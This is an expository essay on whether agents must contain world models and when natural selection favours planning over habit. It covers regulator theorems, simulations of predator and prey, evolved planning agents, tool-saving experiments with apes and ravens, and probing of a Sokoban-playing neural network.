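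The beliefs are another way of writing the set Q, so ascribing them adds nothing to what an observer already knew about the regulator's behaviour. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the goal, Q and the boundary of the agent, and that different choices would lead to different beliefs. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that any good regulator can be described as having a model, but not the claim that it contains one in a stronger sense.

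Ruffini tries to do without an observer's choice of beliefs by measuring shared information. He treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs and defines K as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. The regulator contains a model of the world if one can describe the two together more briefly than separately, which makes the shared information

I = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

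greater than zero. He calls a regulator good if the record of what the world does is simpler with the regulator on than off. If the difference is Δ bits, he proves that the probability of any particular pair of programs, given the record, is at most a constant times 2^(I − Δ).

Suppose a day's temperatures take 1,000 bits to describe with the regulator off and 200 with it on, so that Δ is 800. Each bit by which I falls short of 800 halves the upper limit on the probability. But the regulator can't share more information with its world than it contains, apart from small corrections. If a thermostat's shortest program is 100 bits long, I is at most about 100, and the theorem assigns a tiny probability to that thermostat and its world even if an engineer has just installed it. This is because the probabilities come from a starting assumption that favours short programs. They apply to the unseen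 programs that might have produced a record, and can't replace direct inspection of a device that someone can open.

### Agents with many goals

Artificial intelligence researchers have long disputed whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from constant interaction with it, without internal representations. A thermostat can do its one job with a simple rule, but other agents can pursue many different goals in the same environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that Brooks's account is incomplete for an agent that is competent at enough goals.

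In their setting, P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charging point, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent has at least two possible actions;
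- the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change;
- the agent observes the whole state and always acts in the same way given the same goal and history;
- for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If n is greater than 1, an investigator who knows only how the agent would act for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every probability, with an error of at most

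|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The investigator estimates the agent's model by offering it bets. Suppose pressing a lever delivers food 30% of the time. The investigator gives the agent a choice between two goals, getting food at most r times in 100 presses or getting it more than r times. When r is 10, a competent agent aims for more than 10. When r is 50, it aims for at most 50. An optimal agent switches when r reaches 30, so the investigator can infer that the probability is about 0.3. A less competent agent may switch slightly early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

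If P is 0.3, the goal depth n is 101 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.20. But if it achieves that same fraction at a depth of 10,001, the limit falls to 0.02, so an agent that often fails at very long tasks may still contain an accurate model. The limit is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, an optimal agent with n = 101 could be wrong by 0.0045, more than four times the true value.

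Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its behaviour need not place any useful limit on the probabilities. A rat choosing between two levers for its next press only needs to know which is more likely to deliver food. It would make the same choice whether the levers delivered food 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 10%.

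They tested a simplified version of the method on artificial agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

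These results are the best support for the claim that some agents must contain a model. They don't apply to every agent that does well in its environment, because they assume competence at goals that the environment may never require. For example, few animals need to get food at most 30 times in 100 attempts. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal would need a model if it had to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill it. Whether natural selection favours such an animal depends on the tasks it faces and on what it must give up to solve them.

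The model may also lack causal information. Suppose pressing the lever always turns on a light and makes a click at the same moment. An agent can learn this and achieve its goals without knowing whether the light causes the click. If someone removes the bulb, the agent can't predict whether the click will still occur. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. Adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge.

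### Containing a model without using it

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a huge table could list the best action for every goal and history. The world model's probabilities could be recovered from the table, although nothing in it predicts an outcome or compares two actions.

A table like this soon becomes impractical. With 20 states, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten places to visit. But an agent that visits the places in order could handle all of them with a table of only 400 entries, one for each combination of current place and next destination. Success at long sequences is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the goals also require the agent to compare courses of action, as the bets on the lever do. Even then, the agent could have stored the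 answer to each bet.

Researchers can test whether a system uses the information it contains by changing that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. This test can show that the information is more than an unused record, but a system can pass it without planning. If an engineer raises the running total in the heater that accumulates errors, the heater gives more heat, as it would in colder weather. It uses the total without comparing possible outputs. To show that a rat plans, a researcher would also need evidence that, when it turned left, it had predicted where the right arm of the maze leads.

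## When selection favours planning over reflex and habit

A rat that can predict where both arms of a maze lead can rule out the wrong one without walking down it. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, sorted creatures by where they test options like these.

Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, so each creature is itself a trial. If a bird inherits a taste for poisonous red berries, the taste dies with the bird. Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat those that bring a reward. If a Skinnerian bird falls ill after eating a red berry and survives, it avoids red berries afterwards. Popperian creatures, named after Karl Popper, run some of their trials in imagination, which in Popper's words "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". A bird that has watched another bird collapse beside the bush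 might predict what the berries would do to it, and never eat one.

To reject an action in advance, a creature needs what Dennett calls an inner environment. This must contain enough information about the outside world that the actions it favours are usually the ones that would work. It doesn't have to be a replica, since imagining a hot stove can stop someone from touching it without reproducing the heat.

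In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls these creatures deliberate caricatures and describes animals that fall between them. One is the rat that learns from illness to refuse a taste or smell. Dennett regards this aversion as a simple substitute for a model. It is easily triggered by mistake, so the rat will also refuse harmless food with the same smell. The rat avoids a dangerous trial without ever comparing the results of eating and not eating, so it is not planning.

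### When a fixed routine is enough

Dennett compares two ways of organising a mission. Spies may each know only enough to do their own part, whereas members of a commando team learn as much as possible about the whole plan so that they can improvise when something goes wrong. A weaverbird seems to build its nest the way the spies work, through simple routines that fit together. The nests are excellent, but the routines work only while the surroundings stay much as they were when the routines evolved. Beavers, for example, dislike the sound of running water, and when a researcher named Wilsson played recordings of it, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

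In *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of a 1996 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment. He called this the environmental complexity thesis. Complexity here means variety that matters to the organism. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) gives the example of a reed warbler with a cuckoo's egg in its nest. The egg may look almost exactly like the warbler's own, but the difference greatly affects the warbler's chances of raising a brood. A warbler can respond by rejecting eggs more readily after seeing a cuckoo nearby.

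The environmental complexity thesis covers much more than planning. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, applies it to bacteria, whose genomes tend to contain more signalling proteins when their surroundings are more complex. Reflexes and habits also deal with complexity. Godfrey-Smith still saw value in the thesis when he looked back at his book in *Complexity revisited*. However, the thesis explains why an animal would use information but doesn't explain why it would use that information to plan.

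Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, examine when even a simple use of information pays. One of their examples is a jellyfish that swims hard all the time. It escapes predators without having to detect them, but wastes energy when none are near. A mutant with touch receptors swims hard only when it senses a predator. If p is how often a predator is present, the mutant does better when

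B(1 − f)(1 − p) − Lmp > cost of the receptors.

Here B is the benefit of resting when there is no predator, L is the loss from failing to flee when there is one, f is the rate of false alarms and m is the rate of missed predators.

Suppose predators are present a quarter of the time, with B = 4 and L = 20. A jellyfish with 30% false alarms and 10% misses gains 4 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 2.1 from resting and loses 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5 from its misses, so the receptors are worth having if they use up less than 1.6. With the same receptors but a higher threshold for fleeing, it might have 10% false alarms and 30% misses. It would then make mistakes 15% of the time instead of 25%, but the receptors would be worth only 1.2. Turner and colleagues find that the right bias can make even poor sensors worth having, because it controls the most harmful mistakes.

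An environment can also be too regular for information to be useful. If predators became so deadly that L rose to 100, a jellyfish that failed to detect 10% of them would lose 2.5 from those misses and gain only 2.1 from resting. It would do better to swim all the time, even if the receptors used no energy.

Planning has stricter requirements. Situations must vary too much for stored responses to cover them, but still follow regularities that a model can capture. A rat gains nothing from imagining both arms of a maze if an experimenter moves the food at random. There must also be time to think. An animal that sees its attacker a fraction of a second before impact needs a reflex, however good its model is. Finally, better choices must raise the animal's fitness by more than the delay and the brain tissue needed for planning lower it.

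### Comparing unlike outcomes

A rat with a model of a maze can predict that the left arm leads to food and the right arm to water, but to choose between them it also needs some way of ranking the outcomes. Spurrett uses "preferences" for the internal states that do this, which represent how valuable different actions or conditions are to the animal at the time.

Choosing well is hard because actions have several kinds of drawbacks and benefits. A thirsty rat may have to weigh a drink against the risk from an owl near the water, and its needs will change once it drinks. Spurrett argues that a common scale of value lets an animal make such trade-offs. He also argues that selection should favour preferences in animals with many possible actions whose drawbacks and benefits differ. He extends the environmental complexity thesis to include complexity inside the animal, since a body with many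 muscles needs coordination even in simple surroundings.

Some conflicts have a simpler solution. Sea slugs eat almost anything, including their own eggs, but while they lay eggs they release a hormone that suppresses eating, so they don't have to represent their eggs as a bad meal. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has suggested that a fairly fixed order of priorities of this kind is enough for most animals. Spurrett's best reply is that a strict order rules out worthwhile trade-offs. If safety always came before food, a starving animal would refuse a large meal to avoid the slightest risk.

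In experiments by Shizgal and Conover, rats chose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, and took account of what they would give up. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the rats must represent both rewards on one scale. Spurrett makes the weaker claim that a common scale is one good way to choose efficiently. Such a scale also has drawbacks, and he thinks no real organism has a complete and consistent set of preferences.

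An animal can have preferences without planning. A rat with a habit may store a higher value for turning left than for turning right, whereas a rat that plans applies its values to the outcomes it predicts. Spurrett's argument therefore explains one thing a planner needs, but an animal could have preferences for other reasons.

### How much novelty makes planning pay

Imagine an animal whose habits succeed 90% of the time in familiar situations and 50% of the time in new ones. A rival that plans succeeds 88% of the time in both, but pays the equivalent of 5 percentage points to feed the extra brain tissue and 3 for slower decisions. Its net score is 80%. If n is the share of situations that are new, planning does better when

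90 − 40n < 80,

which means that more than a quarter of situations must be new.

An animal that uses habit in familiar situations and plans only in new ones can do better still. The tissue needed for planning lowers its net return in every situation, but the delay lowers it only when the animal plans. It nets 85% in familiar situations and 80% in new ones, an average of (85 − 5n)%, where n is the fraction of situations that are new. This beats habit alone when n exceeds 1/7 (about 14%).

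| Share of new situations | Habit alone | Planning every time | Habit, with planning when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 80% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| 25% | 80% | 80% | 83.75% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 82.5% |

The mixed strategy depends on recognising which situations are new. An animal that mistook a new danger for a familiar one would respond out of habit and put itself at risk.

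All the figures are invented, but they show why novelty alone does not favour planning. If the animal's model were useless in new situations, so that planning succeeded only 50% of the time there, its net score would be 42% after the deduction for planning, and it would do worse than habit however common those situations were. Planning is also favoured only if new situations keep arising. A mouse that moves to a new field may plan its first trips to the feeding places, but if they stay where they are, it will soon have a habit for each and rarely need its planner, which it must still maintain.

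### A chase with and without planning

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a situation that habits may not cover, because it changes while the animal acts. They wanted to know whether the move from water to land gave vertebrates a reason to plan. As vertebrates began to move onto land around 380 million years ago, their visual range increased about a hundredfold. A fish that sees a predator coming may have about a second to react, whereas a land animal may have much longer.

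The simulated prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to a refuge at least 14 moves away. A predator started at a random place and moved one and a half times as fast as the prey on average. It chased the prey three quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise.

Some of the prey planned by tree search. Before each move, a prey animal imagined moving in some direction, then the predator's likely response, then its own next move, and so on. It repeated this many times, exploring the more promising lines further, and used the imagined results to choose its real move. The prey planned again after the predator moved. If it couldn't see the predator, it considered various places the predator might be.

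Mugan and MacIver let the prey imagine between 1 and 5,000 states before each move. Even 5,000 states were too few to examine every route to the refuge, because with four directions to choose from, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves and about 268 million sequences of 14.

The other prey acted from habit. Mugan and MacIver gave them routes that had brought the best planners to safety. Each prey animal picked a route, favouring those that had worked before, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

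They first tested the prey in an empty grid that resembled open water, and limited how far it could see to between one and five squares. Prey that saw further survived more often and gained more from imagining extra states. But planning still had no clear advantage over habit. Nearly all successful routes followed the edge of the grid, and prey that repeated them survived about as often as prey that imagined 5,000 states.

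Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight, and let the prey see any distance where nothing was in the way. They measured clutter by its entropy,

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

where q is the share of squares with an obstacle. They generated 20 layouts at each of ten levels, from 0.0 to 0.9. The shares of blocked squares in the table follow from the formula.

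| Clutter (entropy) | Squares blocked | Planning with 5,000 states compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0–0.3) | Up to 5% | No significant difference in survival |
| Middling (0.4–0.6) | 8–15% | Planning prey survived more often |
| High (0.7–0.9) | 19–32% | No significant difference in survival |

In the intermediate layouts, prey that planned hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight, and lured the predator away from the route to the refuge. The best move depended on what the predator had just done, so a route that had worked once might lead straight to the predator the next time. In the other layouts, successful routes were more alike, and prey could follow them by habit.

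The benefit of planning depended on how far the prey could see as well as on cover. When Mugan and MacIver restricted the prey's vision to five squares or fewer in the layouts with the most varied escape routes, planning prey did no better than habit-driven prey with unrestricted vision. Because they saw the predator infrequently, they often planned around a position it had already left.

Mugan and MacIver also built a version of the prey that followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when it entered or crossed open, well-connected areas. It survived about as often as prey that planned before every move. Planning less often in this way would lower the amount of novelty needed for selection to favour the ability to plan.

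Mugan and MacIver compared the pattern of gaps between obstacles in their grids with the pattern in natural habitats. The layouts where planning had an advantage resembled savanna, with patches of cover and open ground. Open water has too little cover to resemble these layouts, and coral reefs and dense seagrass have too much. The comparison is indirect because a flat map leaves out depth and height, and animals in water and trees can escape in three dimensions.

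### What the simulation gave the planner

The planning prey had a complete map of the grid and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A real animal may not know that a gap in the bushes is blocked, or may expect a fox to chase like a dog. The results therefore show what planning can achieve with a very good model. An animal with a poor model might do better to follow a route that has worked before.

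Mugan and MacIver did not penalise the prey for the time or energy it used to plan. They note that the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of steps an animal looks ahead, while the computation needed to use a habit stays the same. In the earlier example, their simulation would measure the difference between 88% and the success rate of habit, but not the 8 points that planning takes away.

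The habits were also unusually rigid. The prey chose a whole route at the start and could not turn aside when the predator appeared in front of it. Real habits can depend on cues, so an animal can learn to respond differently to a predator on its left than to one on its right. Habits like these might have closed some of the gap between habit and planning. But in a layout with 200 free squares, there are about 40,000 combinations of positions for the two animals, and few animals would survive long enough to learn a response to each. Mugan and MacIver reduced this problem for the habit-driven prey by starting it with the planner's successful routes.

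Only the prey planned, because simulating two planners would have required too much computation. Mugan and MacIver expect that a planning predator would benefit in similar conditions, citing birds of prey that use trees to ambush their victims. That is plausible, but it leaves open what would happen if both animals planned. A predator that could anticipate where the prey would hide might make hiding much less useful.

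### Better bodies or better foresight

An animal that escapes too rarely might do better by running faster instead of thinking further ahead. In *The Introspective Agent*, Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022) compared such improvements in a simulated predator. They trained neural networks to control the predator and its prey in a circular arena with three obstacles, and varied the predator's speed, how far it could see and how strongly later rewards influenced its training.

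They called the last of these planning ability, but it differs from the tree search in Mugan and MacIver's simulation. They set a discount factor, γ, which determines how much a later reward is worth. A catch 50 steps away keeps about 60% of its value when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.5% when γ is 0.90. A high γ encourages behaviour that is rewarded later, but the predator doesn't have to predict and compare the outcomes of several actions, so "foresight" is a safer word than "planning".

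The table shows how many prey the predator caught in 10,000 steps when it was 20% faster than the prey.

| How far the predator saw | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.93 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short range | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Medium range | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Whole arena, except behind obstacles | 66 | 118 | 132 |

As in the earlier simulation, planning further ahead helped only when the animal could see far enough. But speed often made a greater difference. The slowest predators moved at the same speed as the prey, and the fastest moved 40% faster. Among predators that planned furthest ahead, the fastest caught 2.4 times as many prey as the slowest when both had short sight, and 6.9 times as many when both had long sight. Planning further ahead helped little or not at all at either extreme of speed, perhaps because very slow predators could not catch the prey anyway and very fast ones could catch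 it without planning.

These figures don't show that greater speed generally brings more benefit than a higher γ for the resources it requires. Speed and γ have no common unit, so it is unclear how large an increase in γ should be compared with a 40% increase in speed. Natural selection between them depends on their effects on reproduction, after accounting for the resources an animal needs for its muscles, eyes and brain.

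Pratt and colleagues subtracted an energy penalty for sight and foresight from each predator's score. When the penalty for long sight was small, the best predator had both long sight and a high γ. When it was large, the best predator had short sight and little foresight, even if foresight carried no penalty. They based the penalties on the spread of the predators' scores, not on measurements of real eyes and brains, so the result shows how the best design can change but doesn't predict where the change would occur in nature. It also gives a reason why a lineage that plans poorly might not evolve to plan better. Selection may favour longer legs or sharper eyes instead if they bring a larger gain for the same energy.

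### From a benefit to an origin

Neither simulation involved evolution. Mugan and MacIver gave their prey a working planner and measured how much it helped. For a planner to evolve by selection, earlier and cruder versions must also have been useful, as partial wings may have been.

The simulation results offer some support for the idea that planning can improve gradually. In moderately cluttered environments, survival tended to rise as the prey imagined more states, so an animal that could already plan a little might benefit from planning slightly better. But even the weakest planner in the simulation had a map, a model of the predator and a way of using them to choose its moves. The simulation doesn't show how an animal without these parts could acquire them.

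Dennett admits that he said too little about the same step, from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures. He now suggests, as an untested sketch, that the first Popperian creatures ranked their options by immediate feelings. An animal might recoil from an option because it resembled something that had hurt it, without working out what would happen. Such feelings would need only a modest change to ordinary learning, and could save an animal's life before it had a detailed model.

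Mugan and MacIver think early mammals probably first used planning where events moved slowly, rather than in chases. For instance, they might have used smell to find a route to an insect nest while avoiding a predator's den. Such a route could later become a habit. Long sight and life among patches of cover might then have led selection to extend planning, making it fast enough to deal with a moving enemy.

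A trait can also be useful in conditions that would not have produced it. Pratt and colleagues trained predators with long-range vision and then tested them with short-range vision. Those with more foresight did better, although foresight had not helped predators trained only with short-range vision. Pratt and colleagues compare this with whales and dolphins, whose ancestors lived on land before returning to the sea. Someone who studied only living whales might conclude that the sea had favoured their intelligence from the start.

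The effect of an environment on a lineage depends on the abilities the lineage already has. In the jellyfish example, receptors that missed 10% of predators became useless when the predators were deadlier. A jellyfish that missed only 1% would lose 0.25 from its misses and still gain 2.1 from resting, so it would keep its receptors if their upkeep was low enough. Turner and colleagues show that the same environmental change can cause one population to lose its ability to use information and another to improve it. A patchy landscape might likewise favour better planning in animals that already plan a little, while others evolve armour, poison or speed.

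Reptiles complicate any simple account based on life on land. Many live on land and see well, but there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest that brain size or the speed of neural computation may have limited them, since planning further ahead requires much more computation. If so, long-range vision and patchy cover are not enough to produce planners.

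Jumping spiders and cephalopods, such as octopuses, fit the account better. According to Mugan and MacIver, these animals provide the best evidence of planning among invertebrates, and both groups have much sharper sight than most of their relatives. However, sharp sight also helps animals that don't plan, and two groups are a small sample to generalise from. A stronger test would compare many pairs of closely related species, with one species in each pair living among patches of cover and the other on open ground. If patchy cover favours planning, the species living among it should usually be better at choosing a new route when a familiar one becomes dangerous.

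## Evidence that selection produces planners

People plan, so natural selection has led to planning at least once, but no one can observe how it happened. Researchers have instead studied simulated evolution, the choices of other animals, and artificial networks trained by reward.

### Telling planning from habit

A long series of correct actions can come from habit. Suppose a rat hears a click whenever food arrives. The click becomes rewarding, so the rat learns to press a lever that produces it, and then to climb a ramp that leads to the lever. In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, Daw describes a prominent theory of the brain in which animals learn whole sequences by this chaining, without searching through possible actions.

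One sign of planning is a correct choice the first time an animal meets a new situation, before any reward could have taught it what to do. The situation has to be different enough to rule out habit, because a habit learned at one fork in a path may carry over to another that looks similar.

A second sign of planning is that an animal changes its behavior when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar. In another cage, an experimenter gives it sugar and then makes it ill, so that it no longer wants sugar. The rat is then returned to the lever, which now delivers nothing, because a rat that tasted the sugar again could learn from the taste to stop pressing. The rat should press less than before if it predicts that pressing leads to sugar, and as much as before if pressing is a habit.

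Experiments by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and others found that when a food reward is devalued, rats often press the lever for it less if their training was moderate but keep pressing if it was very long, as expected if a habit had taken over. Daw and Dayan (2014), in *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation*, regard it as largely a truism that humans and other animals use models for prediction and control. But using a model takes a lot of computation, and simpler methods can often produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to test in each case whether the animal is using one.

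The most direct evidence that a system plans comes from changing one of its internal states and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match, as with the heater's running total. But the state is part of a plan only if it represents steps several moves ahead.

### Evolving how far to look ahead

Baczewski and Tani, in *Evolving Planning Behaviors in an Artificial Ecosystem*, simulated agents that competed for food on a grid with obstacles. Before moving, each agent sent an imaginary point across the squares it could sense. When the point reached food, the agent followed its route. Food attracted the point and obstacles repelled it, with a total force of

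F = Σ F(obstacles) − k Σ F(food).

Agents with a small k looked for a route around the obstacles, while those with a large k headed almost straight for the food, which Baczewski and Tani call reactive behaviour. Searching took longer than moving, so a rival might eat the food before a careful agent got there. But crossing an obstacle used up energy, and agents with too little energy died. Those with enough produced offspring whose k differed slightly from their own.

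When the obstacles were simple, the population drifted towards reactive behaviour. In a harder layout, reactive agents kept crossing obstacles until they died out. The parameter k, which set how far an agent would go out of its way to avoid an obstacle, settled at about a fifth of the value that made an agent almost perfectly reactive. The result depended on careful choices by the experimenters, who report that the agents died out under some settings. It is also weak evidence about how planning originated, because every agent could search in imagination from the start and evolution only adjusted k.

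Minoya, Unemi and colleagues, in *A Constructive Approach to the Evolution of the Planning Ability*, let evolution change how much an agent searched. Minoya, in *A Constructive Approach for Investigating the Emergence of the Primitive Functions*, a doctoral thesis, describes the experiment in full. Each agent had to stack five numbered blocks in order, moving one at a time on a table with only a few spaces. Before each move, it explored possible arrangements of the blocks and headed for the best it had found. The only thing it inherited was its planning limit p, the number of arrangements from which it could search further. If a is the average number of moves it needed, its fitness in one set of runs was

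1 / (0.9 × (a − 11)/489 + 0.1 × p/200).

The second term penalizes planning. If raising p from 2 to 40 cuts the moves needed for an easy puzzle from 16 to 12, fitness falls from 98 to 46. If the same increase cuts the moves needed for a hard puzzle from 100 to 20, fitness rises from 6 to 27.

Minoya started each population of 20 with planning limits between 1 and 3 and ran it for 300 generations. At the lowest limit, an agent effectively moved at random, because all the arrangements it considered looked equally good. Planning limits stayed low on the easiest puzzle and rose much higher on harder ones.

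They grew less when agents worked in pairs. In one version, both agents made plans and the pair carried out the better one. An agent whose partner searched a long way ahead did best with a limit of about 1 to 10, since it could use its partner's plans and avoid most of the penalty. Minoya compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each bears only part of the loss.

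These agents went from almost no foresight to a good deal of it, which supports the idea that selection can extend planning once an animal can look ahead a little. But Minoya supplied the search method, the rules for moving blocks, and a score for how close each arrangement was to the goal, all of which an animal would have to evolve or learn.

### Building a bridge without a plan

In *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours*, Robinson, Ellis and Channon put simulated animals on a 20-by-20 grid, with a reward on the far side of a river. To reach it, an animal had to carry stones to the river one at a time and drop them in the water to make a bridge. It died if it moved onto a trap or entered the water without putting down a stone.

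Each animal had two neural networks. Robinson and colleagues built the first by hand to find routes towards whatever attracted the animal and around whatever repelled it. The second, a small decision network, set whether stones, water, traps and the reward would attract the animal, repel it or have no effect, and whether the animal would pick up or put down a stone. Only the decision network evolved. In each round, the program tested three animals from a population of 250 and replaced the worst with an offspring of the other two.

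An animal scored nothing unless it reached the reward, so picking up a stone did not raise its score unless it also completed the remaining steps. When Robinson and colleagues began with a river two squares wide, every animal scored zero, so selection could not favour any of them. They then tested each animal on three maps, one with a finished bridge, one with a river one square wide, and one with the wider river. Across 15 simulations, it took an average of 5,700 rounds for 80% of the animals tested to solve the first map, and about 99,000 rounds for each of the others. The fastest population solved all three in 13,000 rounds, and the slowest took 437,750.

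The successful animals picked up the nearest stone, carried it towards the reward, dropped it in the river and went back for another. Robinson and colleagues then gave them a wider river and a wall of traps, which moved into an animal's path when its bridge was half built. The animal immediately continued the bridge in a new direction.

This apparent change of plan came from the hand-built network, which recalculated the route as soon as the wall moved. The decision network couldn't make plans. Its only inputs were what the animal was standing on and whether it was carrying a stone, and the same inputs always gave the same outputs, so it worked like a short list of rules, such as "if carrying a stone, head for the reward". Selection produced these rules from random connections, and they solved a problem that programmers would usually solve with a planner. The experiment is better evidence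 that selection can find a substitute for planning than that it can find planning itself.

### Apes and ravens that saved tools

In 2006, Mulcahy and Call published an experiment in which bonobos and orangutans kept tools for later use. According to *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018), the apes first learned to get a reward from an apparatus by inserting a tube, with at least 11 practice trials. They also learned to reach a bottle with a hook, with at least five.

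In each test, the experimenters blocked access to the apparatus and let the ape choose between one useful tool and three useless objects. They then led the ape into a waiting room and cleared away whatever it had left behind. Later they let it return and use the tool if it had brought the right one. The apes had 16 trials with the tube and a one-hour delay, 12 with the tube and a 14-hour delay, and 16 with the hook and a one-hour delay. They did well above the 25% success rate expected from choosing at random.

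Mulcahy and Call added a fourth test to rule out simple conditioning. Two new apes learned to use the hook, but in the test they received a reward just for bringing it back. If the first apes had merely learned that carrying a tool led to a reward, the new ones should have learned this too. The new apes brought back the hook in only 2 of 16 trials, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the first apes had planned.

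Kabadayi and Osvath published a similar experiment on ravens in 2017. The birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to give a human a bottle cap as a token, each for a piece of good food. They had at least eight practice trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap. They also spent five minutes with the useless objects, which earned them nothing. The table lists the tests in the order the ravens took them.

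| Test | Trials with stone | Trials with token | Small reward also on offer | Delay | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 36 | No | 15 minutes | 25% |
| Second | 14 | 14 | Yes | 15 minutes | 20% |
| Third | 6 | 6 | No | 17 hours | 25% |
| Fourth | 14 | 14 | Yes | None | 20% |

The ravens did well in the first test and somewhat worse in the second, when they could take a small piece of food immediately instead of the stone or token. They were nearly perfect in the last two. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens, like apes, plan flexibly.

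### The same choices from associative learning

Lind showed that animals could make these choices without predicting anything. In his model, an animal stores a value v for each action in the presence of a particular object, and a value w for the object itself. After each action, the two values change by

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v) and Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w),

where u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning. Lind set α at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6.

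The first time a raven gives a token to the human, it gets food, and the value of seeing the human rises from 0 to 1.2. On the next trial, picking up the token leads to something worth 1.2, so the value of picking it up begins to rise too. After 35 trials, both values are close to 6, ignoring a small deduction that Lind made for the effort of each action. The chance of choosing an action is proportional to eᵛ, where v is the action's value. If a small piece of food is worth 2, the raven is about 55 times as likely to take the token (e⁴ ≈ 55). It chooses the token simply because the token has become more attractive than the food, although the choice appears to show self-control.

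Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the same training and tests, and they chose the useful objects far more often than the useless ones. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had, because they had more practice and had already learned that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed w from the model, the simulated animals failed and increasingly took the small reward. The simplest kind of habit learning therefore can't explain the results, but a slightly richer kind can.

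Lind's model fits some of the results poorly. It underestimates how well the ravens did with the stone, and its worst match is the fourth ape test, on which Mulcahy and Call had based their argument against conditioning. Lind suggests that the new apes did badly because a long time passed between picking up the hook and getting a reward without using it. This is plausible, but he came up with the explanation after seeing the result. The test also involved only two apes.

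Lind concludes only that researchers can't rule out associative learning in these two experiments, and he says his model can't yet account for experiments on birds that store food. Changing the value of the reward would test planning better than lengthening the delay. Experimenters could make the good food unattractive to a raven, then offer it the token before it had exchanged another one. In Lind's model, the token would keep its old value, while a raven that planned could reject it at the first opportunity. Lind recommends giving no rewards during such tests, so that animals can't learn from them. In the ape and raven experiments, experimenters rewarded the correct choice in nearly every test, which gave the animals more training.

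### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers can examine an artificial network far more closely than a raven's brain. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

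The network trained on 250 million moves using reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search method, but they arranged its units in a grid that matched the board and let it do three rounds of computation before each move.

Bush and colleagues first looked for plans in the network's activity. They trained simple formulas, called probes, to read the activity at each square and predict whether the player would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes that received only the picture of the board, so the network's activity already contained much of the information about what it was going to do.

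Bush and colleagues then watched the plans develop. In some puzzles, the network began with a direct route for a box and replaced it with a longer one when the direct route was blocked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. It built routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, the plans became more accurate during the wait. The network also formed plans for puzzles unlike those it had trained on, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared.

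Finally, they changed the network's plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They then altered its activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use and the first step of the long route as its next direction. The table shows how often the network solved the puzzle by the long route after these changes and after random changes of similar size.

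| Layer changed | Player's route: plan changed | Player's route: random change | Box's route: plan changed | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

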